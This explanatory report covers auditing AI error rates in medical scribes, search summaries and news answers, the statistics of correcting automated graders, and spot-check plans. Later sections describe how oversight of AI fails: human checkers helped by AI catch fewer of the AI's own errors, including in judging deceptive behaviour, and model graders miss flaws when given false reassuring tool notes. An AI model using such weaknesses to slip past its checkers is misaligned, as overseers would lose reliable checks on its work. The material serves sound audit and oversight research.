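If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts had a serious error, the total would be about 400. But a different sample of 356 drafts might, by chance, have included 14 with a serious error, or 25. A confidence interval shows how much this chance variation could have moved the estimate.

Suppose that a share *p* of all drafts have a serious error and that someone picks *n* of them at random. On average, the sample will contain *np* drafts with a serious error, and the standard deviation, which measures how much this number typically varies between samples, is

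√(*np*(1 − *p*))

In about 95% of samples, the number lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The 95% confidence interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed number, here 19, would be that close to the average.

| If the true rate were | Average number in 356 drafts | Standard deviation | Position of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 standard deviations above |
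| 3.4% | 12.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 above |
| 5.3% | 18.9 | 4.2 | At the average |
| 8.2% | 29.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 below |
| 10% | 35.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 below |

A result of 19 would be very surprising if the true rate were 2% or 10%, but not if it were anywhere from about 3.4% to 8.2%. Across the whole pilot, this interval corresponds to roughly 260 to 620 drafts with a serious error. The 95% means that if many hospitals took random samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the hospital's true rate.

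The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of drafts checked, and hardly at all on their share of the total. A random sample of 356 drafts from 7.5 million would give almost the same range. A large hospital therefore doesn't need to check many more notes than a small one to estimate its error rate equally well. But halving the width takes about four times as many drafts, and very rare errors require much larger samples (see the section on spot-check plans).

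### What the interval leaves out

The calculation assumes a random sample, which the pilot did not have. Its physicians were volunteers and early adopters, who may have used the scribe more skilfully than their colleagues would. Despite repeated reminders, most of them also assessed fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for, and they decided which ones to skip. A busy physician might skip the long, complicated visits, where a scribe could well make more mistakes, and this would make the estimate too low. A physician annoyed by a bad draft might be more likely to report it, which would make the estimate too high. Collecting more drafts in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting either bias.

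The physicians also judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. They knew better than anyone what they had meant, but they could not report errors they didn't notice. The 5.3% therefore includes only drafts in which a physician found a serious error. If the physicians recognised 60% of the drafts with serious errors, the true rate would be 8.9%, above the top of the interval.

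Severity ratings also depended on individual judgment. One physician gave a 3 to a draft that wrongly said the patient was on methadone, while the false diagnosis of diabetes got a 4. If physicians separated 3s from 4s slightly differently, the number of errors counted as serious would change.

Finally, the 356 drafts came from only about 30 physicians. A scribe may do consistently badly with one doctor who mumbles or sees complicated patients, so 12 drafts from the same doctor tell a hospital less than 12 drafts from different doctors. Statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by the design effect:

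design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of drafts per doctor, and *ρ* measures how alike one doctor's drafts are, from 0 (no more alike than drafts from different doctors) to 1 (identical). With 12 drafts per doctor and, for illustration, a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 1.55. The 356 drafts then carry about as much information as 230 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 3.1% and 9.0%. A higher *ρ* would widen it further.

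### A random sample checked against recordings

A hospital could avoid most of these problems by numbering every draft and having a computer pick some at random, so that no doctor could choose which to include. Reviewers who had not been at the visits would then compare each selected draft with the recording, so nobody would have to rely on memory. If two reviewers worked separately, the overlap between their lists of errors would help estimate how many both had missed, as with the legal briefs in the previous section. Checking the signed note against the recording as well would show how many of the draft's errors the doctor had corrected, which is the catch rate that the pilot could not measure.

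Recordings don't show what a doctor saw during a physical examination or already knew from the patient's file, so reviewers would sometimes have to ask the doctor. Reviewers may also have to work quickly. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which the vendor kept recordings for only 30 days.

Reviewers also need a clear standard for what counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial scribes against transcripts of 142 consultations. The consultations were recorded with actors, taken from a research collection or written for the study, so no real patient was at risk. AI models listed possible errors, then two other AI reviewers read each note and transcript and were told to reject any error if they could defend doing so. At least one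 error remained in 31.3% of notes.

The researchers then re-examined 115 of the notes, changing only the instruction to the reviewer. Under the strict standard, 27.8% of these notes had an error, compared with 96.5% under a standard that counted errors more readily and was closer to what a colleague might want fixed before the note was signed. The similarity between the 31.3% and the 32% of UC Davis drafts with any reported error means little, because either figure could have been very different under another standard.

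Two clinicians checked small samples of the AI reviewers' decisions. One upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors and the other upheld all 12 they saw. But the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be real, which suggests that the strict count is too low. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have been inclined to agree with anything presented as an error. It would help a hospital to define a serious error in writing before the review begins and keep that definition when it repeats the audit.

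A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI scribe needs to know how often doctors make mistakes in their own notes, because even a perfect audit of the scribe's notes would not show whether it had made medical records worse. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported invented information in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. The vendor had an interest in the result, and the study may have counted too much as invented, since it found inventions in a fifth of doctors' own notes.

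### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reported that all 20 approved vendors had produced notes with inaccuracies.

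| Problem in the test notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |

Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario. Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. On average, the approved vendors scored 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

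The table shows the share of vendors whose scribes made each mistake, so it doesn't mean that scribes record the wrong drug in 60% of visits. Two notes can prove that a scribe makes a certain mistake, but they show almost nothing about how often. If one of a scribe's two notes is wrong, the method used above gives an interval of about 10% to 90% for its error rate. Testing 20 scribes on the same recordings doesn't solve this, because most of them could get the same indistinct drug name wrong.

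The test may also have understated the vendors' error rates. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditor pointed out that a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors arose in testing, not in real use, and that doctors make the final decisions. He added that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. CHCH, a local broadcaster, reported that he said the software was still being tested. But Ontario's health-care providers have been able to buy the approved scribes since April 2025, and the auditor, Shelley Spence, told reporters that her own doctor was using one. Errors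 found in testing must affect which products are approved if the tests are to protect patients.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It considered the existing balance appropriate.

In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a health-care consultant, objected that the audit tested scribes from 2024 and did not cover current use, and that better systems had since appeared. This is a good reason not to apply the results to today's products, but newer scribes still make the same kinds of mistakes. Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026. In one, a scribe replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. In another, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible,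 and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, for which aspirin can be an important treatment. Two of the three scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

The two tests used different recordings and standards, so they can't show how much scribes have improved. Falk also said that about 28% of Canadian physicians now use scribes, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The safety of those notes therefore depends on how well doctors review them.

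### Asking doctors to confirm their review

Ontario's doctors had guidelines telling them to check AI-drafted notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors add a step in which users confirm that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation but promised only to work out with vendors whether mandatory confirmation was feasible in future purchases.

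An attestation would record who confirmed a note and when. It could keep a draft out of the record until someone had taken responsibility for it, and would make it easier to tell who was answerable for a mistake. It might also improve the checking, since people in Le and Kunz's experiments were less complacent when they felt accountable.

It would not record whether or how closely the doctor had read the note, or what they had missed. Suppose that 53 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, as the UC Davis estimate suggests, and that doctors attest to all 1,000.

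| What the doctors do | Notes attested | Serious errors left after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm without reading | 1,000 | 53 |
| Read every note and catch 40% of the errors | 1,000 | 32 |
| Read every note and catch 90% of the errors | 1,000 | 5 |

The attestation records would be identical in all three cases. If most drafts are good, confirming them could also become a habit, as it has for many developers who approve coding agents' actions. A hospital might then feel reassured by a 100% attestation rate when it should be checking some of the signed notes.

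Regulators may also be relying on review. The auditor held up Britain as an example, citing April 2025 guidance that told health-service organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But according to Fox and colleagues, the British regulator's position in 2026 is that a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device, because a clinician is expected to review the summary.

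Taylor and colleagues also suggest monitoring reviewers by tracking how many notes doctors edit heavily or not at all. A sudden rise in unedited notes could be an early sign that doctors are paying less attention. It could also mean that the scribe has improved, so the hospital would need to check a sample of those notes to find out which.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

Most research on scribes has measured time and workload. In *From authoring to editing* (October 2026), Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg pointed out that relying on a doctor's review assumes that the doctor does the review and does it well. They argue that the published evidence supports neither assumption.

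In the Hawaiian pilot by Harvey and colleagues, physicians rated 86.6% of 494 notes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy and made no edits to 21.1%. But the physicians audited their own notes, so an error they missed would not have lowered the rating. Frequent users also spent less time on notes, 5.6 minutes per appointment instead of 7.1. These times combine writing and reading, so they don't establish whether frequent users reviewed too quickly.

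Interviews offer better evidence that at least some doctors read drafts closely. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at UC Irvine Health in early 2026. The clinicians had found drafts that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history, or included a chemotherapy order for someone else because a nurse had come in to discuss it. Several had noticed drafts that stated a possible diagnosis as definite. Such mistakes are easy to miss, and the interviews could only cover the ones clinicians had noticed.

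The interviews also show why the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors doctors catch. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 mentioned edits to keep the record accurate, while 25 mentioned coding and legal requirements and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. A doctor could rewrite a third of a draft to meet an insurer's requirements and still miss an incorrect dose.

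*For the record*, a September 2026 review, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition, an older technology, from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. If doctors caught 88% of the serious errors in the UC Davis drafts, about 50 of the estimated 400 would have remained, compared with about 240 if they caught 40%.

The lower figure may be too optimistic for scribes. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, which often look odd on the page. A scribe writes fluent summaries, and its most common mistake is leaving something out. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five scribes on simulated visits and found that omissions were the most common type of error in each one's notes. A doctor has to remember what was said to catch an omission, because nothing in the note looks wrong.

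A direct test would be to give doctors notes with known errors and count how many they correct. Raka and colleagues propose doing this with medical trainees after simulated visits, and comparing the trainees' performance with their own estimates of it. Simulation keeps planted errors out of real patients' records, but trainees who know they are in an exercise may read more carefully than a doctor at the end of a full clinic. Checking signed notes against recordings would cover doctors' ordinary work, including days when they had little time to read.

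## AI search summaries: auditing with automated graders

Checking a medical note against a recording takes skilled work, so an audit may cover only a few hundred notes. Google produces more search summaries than that every second. To audit systems of this size, researchers often use an automated grader, a model that judges whether another model's output is correct. This makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but the grader's own mistakes distort the measured error rate.

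### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, generated answers with links to sources, at the top of many search pages. The New York Times asked an AI startup, Oumi, to measure how often they are right. Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article. In between, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

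| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |

The searches were questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

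Oumi's program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer, and a second grader, Oumi's HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it added something false, and as fully supported only if every claim in it had support. In February, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.

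The grader saw only the passages that the links pointed to, along with each page's title and address, so some of the missing support may have been elsewhere on the same page. An overview also failed if even one detail was unsupported. The 56% figure therefore doesn't mean that the linked pages contradicted the answer or that Google's model had guessed it.

Google told The Deep View that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

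Errors in the benchmark matter because a correct overview fails if the benchmark's answer is wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a smaller version that Google has fact-checked. But only 9% of the overviews failed, so a difference of three percentage points could account for a third of the apparent errors.

In response to the objection that AI was grading AI, Oumi said it had checked a small sample of the graders' verdicts by hand and accounted for their mistakes. On 25 accurate overviews, the grader that checked whether sources supported the overview made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. A sample of 25 is too small to rule out a much higher error rate, and Oumi gives no such figures for GPT-5, whose verdicts produced the 91% figure. GPT-5's task was easier, though, because it only had to compare an overview with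 a known answer. Oumi also sells tools for building graders, so it benefits if people accept this method.

Google's last objection is the strongest. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so it is harder than a random set of questions. It also notes that the study did not test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results.

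### How often readers open the sources

Google tells readers in small print to double-check its overviews, but few seem to do so by following the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

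Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others, which could explain part of the difference between 8% and 15%. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They recruited about 1,000 American Chrome users and installed a browser extension that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. When a search triggered a summary, people who could see it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. Hiding the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches.

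Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because people also click to read more about a subject and can notice a mistake without clicking. For example, the Times article describes a data analyst in Toronto who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but just below it was a news headline about the mystery surrounding his death.

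Still, the click data suggest that few readers would notice a wrong overview. In the Pew data, readers clicked a link in at most 9% of visits. If 9% of overviews are wrong and readers discover the error whenever they click any link, about 8.2% of all overviews would still be wrong without the reader noticing. Readers must actually catch fewer errors than this assumes, since even those who open a source may find that the cited passage doesn't settle the question.

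### Scaling up to every search

The Times article also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and at a 9% error rate that would be 51 million wrong answers. But this calculation assumes that every search shows an overview and that overviews are wrong as often for real searches as for SimpleQA questions.

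The first assumption is false. Only 18% of the searches in the Pew Research Center data produced a summary, although the share was 60% for searches beginning with a word such as "who" or "why". Agarwal and Sen found overviews on about 42% of searches in January and February 2026. Both samples were American, and Agarwal and Sen's covered only desktop searches. Oumi's study can't supply a better figure because its program repeated a search several times if no overview appeared.

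The error rate for real searches is unknown, so the table below tries three possibilities.

| Share of overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews an hour if 18% of searches show one | If 42% do | If all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9 million | 22 million | 51 million |
| 3% | 3 million | 7 million | 17 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 2 million | 6 million |

With a realistic share of searches, the total reaches tens of millions only if the benchmark's 9% error rate also applies to real searches. That rate is probably too high for simple requests, such as asking for the capital of a country. But real searches can also be vague or concern disputed subjects, and the rate does not count false details added to a correct answer. The lowest estimate in the table is still about a million errors an hour.

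An audit of real searches would give a better estimate. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. But real queries have no answer key, so someone has to decide what a good answer would be.

### News answers graded by journalists

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries grade 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not select them for difficulty. The answers came from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025.

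The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. They rated its accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed views to a broadcaster that the broadcaster hadn't expressed. A problem counted as significant if it could materially affect the aspect being rated, for example by misleading the reader about a fact.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | With a significant sourcing problem |
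|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The headline of the EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. That is an overstatement, because the 45% includes answers whose only significant problem was a missing or incorrect source. The share of answers with a significant accuracy problem was 20%. The 20% can't be compared directly with the 9% for AI Overviews, which came from different questions and a different standard. The study's organisers considered including AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't show them for current news.

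The error rate also depended heavily on the question. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. There were only 30 questions, so a slightly different selection could have changed the overall result considerably.

Journalists could notice problems that a comparison with an answer key would miss, such as Gemini presenting jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. But human graders have weaknesses too. These journalists worked for broadcasters that were campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their content. Their colleagues reviewed every significant problem they reported, but not every answer they passed. This would remove false alarms but leave many missed problems, making the final figures too low.

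The audit was also slow. By the time the results came out in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU and BBC concluded that future evaluations need to be faster, more frequent and larger, which is hard to do with human graders alone.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

An auditor can use an automated grader without taking its verdicts at face value. Suppose the grader flags a share *f* of all answers as wrong. It has a catch rate of *d*, and its clearance rate, *s*, is the share of correct answers that it passes. If the true error rate is *p*, then

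*f* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

The first part is the wrong answers it catches, and the second is the correct answers it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + *s* − 1) ÷ (*d* + *s* − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

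If a grader flags 9% of answers, catches 90% of errors and clears 97% of correct answers, the true error rate is (0.09 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, or about 6.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, 69 are wrong and 931 are correct. The grader flags 62 of the wrong answers and 28 of the correct ones, so nearly a third of its 90 flags are false alarms.

If a grader is lenient, the measured error rate has to be corrected upward instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on the work of AI agents with human labels. The model passed 39.9% of the failures but failed only 1.8% of the successes. If a grader with those rates flagged 9% of outputs, the true error rate would be about 12%. Giving the model the full policy document that the agents were supposed to follow made little difference.

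An auditor has to estimate *d* and *s* by having people label some of the answers. When errors are rare, *s* matters a lot, because flagging even a small share of the many correct answers produces many false alarms. The next table keeps the flagged share at 9% and the catch rate at 90%.

| Correct answers that the grader clears | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 97% | 6.9% |
| 95% | 4.7% |
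| 92% | 1.2% |
| 90% | −1.3% |

A negative error rate is impossible, so the last result would mean that the estimate of *s* was too low or that chance had affected the figures. Too few labelled errors can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items models recommended were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, only three of the labelled recommendations were wrong, so the grader's catch rate was estimated from those three. Three of the four corrected error rates came out below zero.

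Even a hundred or so labels may not be enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a test against human labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and cleared 91 of the 94 others. Its clearance rate was therefore 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99%. If a grader with this record flagged 9% of a set of answers, the corrected error rate could be between zero and about 9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If a grader flags correct answers as often as wrong ones, *d* + *s* − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined.

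A grader's measured accuracy also depends on which labelled answers it is tested on. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used an automated verifier to compare 98,020 claims from overviews with their sources. The verifier agreed with people on 98 of 100 test verdicts and was too lenient on the other two. But the test seems to have used equal numbers of five kinds of verdict, and both mistakes were in the "supported" category. After weighting the verdicts by how common they were in the full set, the paper put the verifier's accuracy at 95.6%. The verifier also never saw about 17% of the facts in the overviews, because the model that extracted the claims had missed them.

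The correction also assumes that the grader performs equally well on the labelled answers and the unlabelled ones. That assumption may fail when the audited model changes. If the new model makes fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones, the grader will catch a smaller share of its errors, and a correction based on the old catch rate will exaggerate the improvement.

### Having people check a random part

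Two-stage sampling avoids this last assumption by taking the human labels from the same answers that the auditor wants to measure. The automated grader judges every answer, and then people judge a random sample of them, including answers the grader didn't flag. The auditor calculates the average difference between the two sets of verdicts on that sample and adjusts the grader's overall result by that amount.

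Suppose a grader flags 9% of 10,000 answers, and people then check 500 at random. The grader had flagged 50 of those 500 (10%), but people find 40 (8%) wrong. The grader's rate is therefore two percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting this from 9% gives an estimated error rate of 7%.

People found errors in 8% of the sample. The grader flagged 10% of the sample but only 9% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample happened to have a slightly higher error rate than the full set. The adjustment accounts for this, so the estimate is usually more precise than one from the human checks alone.

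The adjusted estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor. A poor grader only makes it less precise, so the auditor needs more human checks. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to calculate the number. It depends on *R*², which measures how well the grader's verdicts predict people's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose an audit without a grader would need *n* human checks. With a grader, the number can't fall below

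*n*(1 − *R*²)

however many answers the grader judges. If *n* is 200 and *R*² is 0.7, the minimum is 60. With 2,000 automated verdicts, the audit needs 65 human checks, already close to the minimum.

The grader that catches 90% of errors and clears 97% of correct answers has an *R*² of about 0.59 when 6.9% of answers are wrong. It could therefore reduce 200 human checks to 81 at best, or to about 107 with the simple subtraction above. That is a useful saving, but even a grader that seems this accurate can't replace people. Kim also warns that the planned number of checks depends on an estimate of *R*² from a pilot study.

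People can concentrate their checks where the grader is less reliable, as long as the auditor sets each group's chance of selection in advance and accounts for it in the calculation. In one of Kim's examples, a grader judges 500 items in each of two groups, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 ordinary human checks then takes as few as 94, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. The benefit over checking both groups at the same rate is modest, at most about 13% in the cases Kim compares.

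A larger random check of this kind would have helped Oumi answer Google's complaint about AI grading AI better. It would not have answered the complaint about the questions, because it estimates the error rate only for the answers it samples from. The audit would also need repeating as Google changes its models (see the section on spot-check plans).

### AI help for human checkers

Two-stage sampling treats the human verdicts as correct, but people also make mistakes. An obvious remedy is to give them AI help, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people and 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deceptive behaviour by a model and deciding whether an agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

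One group worked unaided. A second group saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. A third group worked through smaller steps that Google's Gemini had prepared, with many of the answers already filled in. The researchers also had each model answer the questions by itself, to see how people did on the questions the AI got wrong.

| Form of help | Group accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right | Accuracy on all questions |
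|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points | Fell from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Smaller steps | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points | Rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

The smaller steps raised overall accuracy by only two points, and the share of the AI's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Someone who measured only average accuracy would see an improvement. For a checker whose job is to find the AI's mistakes, the drop in corrected errors matters more.

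One reason is that people often failed to recognise the right answer. On one set of questions about deception, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while one of its other two suggestions was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose one of the three suggestions picked the right one, even though the order was random. The smaller steps also often left people with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the steps.

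The study can't prove that the help caused the fall, because there is no record that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the percentages aren't estimates of catch rates in ordinary work. An earlier study from some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), had a milder result. When people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions where the AI was right, and accuracy didn't change significantly where it was wrong.

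Unaided people can still be a useful second check. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. In practice nobody knows this, and across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, rules for choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two.

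Shi and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or showing them evidence without a verdict. The first precaution is especially important in two-stage sampling, because if people see the automated grader's verdicts and tend to agree with them, the measured difference shrinks and the grader looks more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its catalogue study of AI recommendations, where the labelling form displayed the grader's verdict.

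### Graders that defer to their tools

An automated grader can have the same problem when it receives advice from another program. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how eleven language model configurations looked for security flaws in code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. The models also received notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes were true, some falsely said that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely said that an existing check was missing.

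The false reassurances reduced the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and models disputed them far more often than the reassurances. An alarm about a missing check seems to have prompted the model to look for the check, which it then found. A reassurance gave it no reason to look, much as the green "OK" light in the flight simulator gave participants no reason to look at the gauges.

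In an audit, a false reassurance adds to the undetected errors, while someone who investigates a false alarm can discover the mistake. Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help. The best instruction worked in the first set of tests but failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code.

Checking the notes in a separate request worked better. A model first compared each note with the code, and the main review then included the notes it had refuted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false reassurances and did not reduce it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

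## Spot-check plans, from factory inspection to AI agents

The audits described so far estimate how often a system went wrong over a past period. A firm that uses an assistant every day also has to keep deciding whether the latest work is good enough to use, when it can check only a small part of that work. Telephone manufacturers faced the same problem in the 1920s, and their solution is a good starting point for checking AI outputs.

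### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out to protect buyers from bad batches of a product with as little inspection as possible. The Bell System, then the main American telephone company, used their methods widely. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give the simplest procedure:

1. Inspect a random sample of *n* items from the batch.
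2. If at most *c* of them are defective, accept the batch.
3. If more than *c* are defective, inspect the rest of the batch too, and correct or replace every defective item.

A plan like this can go wrong in two ways. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a batch whose defect rate is at the limit of what the buyer will tolerate. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch of the usual, satisfactory quality, which someone then has to inspect in full for little benefit.

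Dodge and Romig worked through an example with batches of 1,000 items, a usual defect rate of 0.45% and a tolerated limit of 3%. Every plan in the table has a consumer's risk of 10%.

| Sample size | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average number inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |
| 325 | 6 | Under 0.1% | 325 |

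The smallest sample leads to the most work because a single defect fails the batch, and good batches often contain a few. Inspecting 170 items and allowing two defects takes the least work.

An operating curve shows how likely a plan is to accept batches of different quality. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the curve for a plan that checks 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. The middle column below comes from that curve. Dodge and Romig assumed that an inspector never overlooks a defect, which is a poor assumption for AI outputs. The last column therefore shows what happens if checkers catch only 40% of the errors in the outputs they check.

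| Share of the batch that is wrong | Chance of acceptance if checkers catch every error | If they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 84.5% |

A batch with 10% errors looks to these checkers like one with 4%, so it usually passes. A firm that copied a factory plan without measuring what share of errors its checkers catch would get much less protection than the plan is meant to provide.

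Even with perfect checkers, some errors get through in accepted batches. If 6% of each large batch is wrong, this plan accepts 62% of batches, so about 3.7% of all outputs are still wrong after inspection. If 12% is wrong, the figure falls to about 1.4%, because most batches fail and get a full check. The plan therefore lets the most errors through when the error rate is moderate.

Two of Dodge and Romig's requirements matter a lot for AI. A batch should contain items made under the same conditions, so a firm shouldn't mix different kinds of task, or outputs from before and after a model update. It must also be possible to inspect the rest of a failed batch. That works for letters waiting to go out, but not for emails an agent has already sent.

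### What a clean sample proves

Passing inspection doesn't establish a batch's error rate. Dodge and Romig stress that their plan uses the number of defects only to decide what to do next, not to estimate quality. But people still want to know what they can conclude from a sample with no errors.

Suppose that *n* random checks find nothing wrong. If the error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make a clean sample only 5% likely:

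(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

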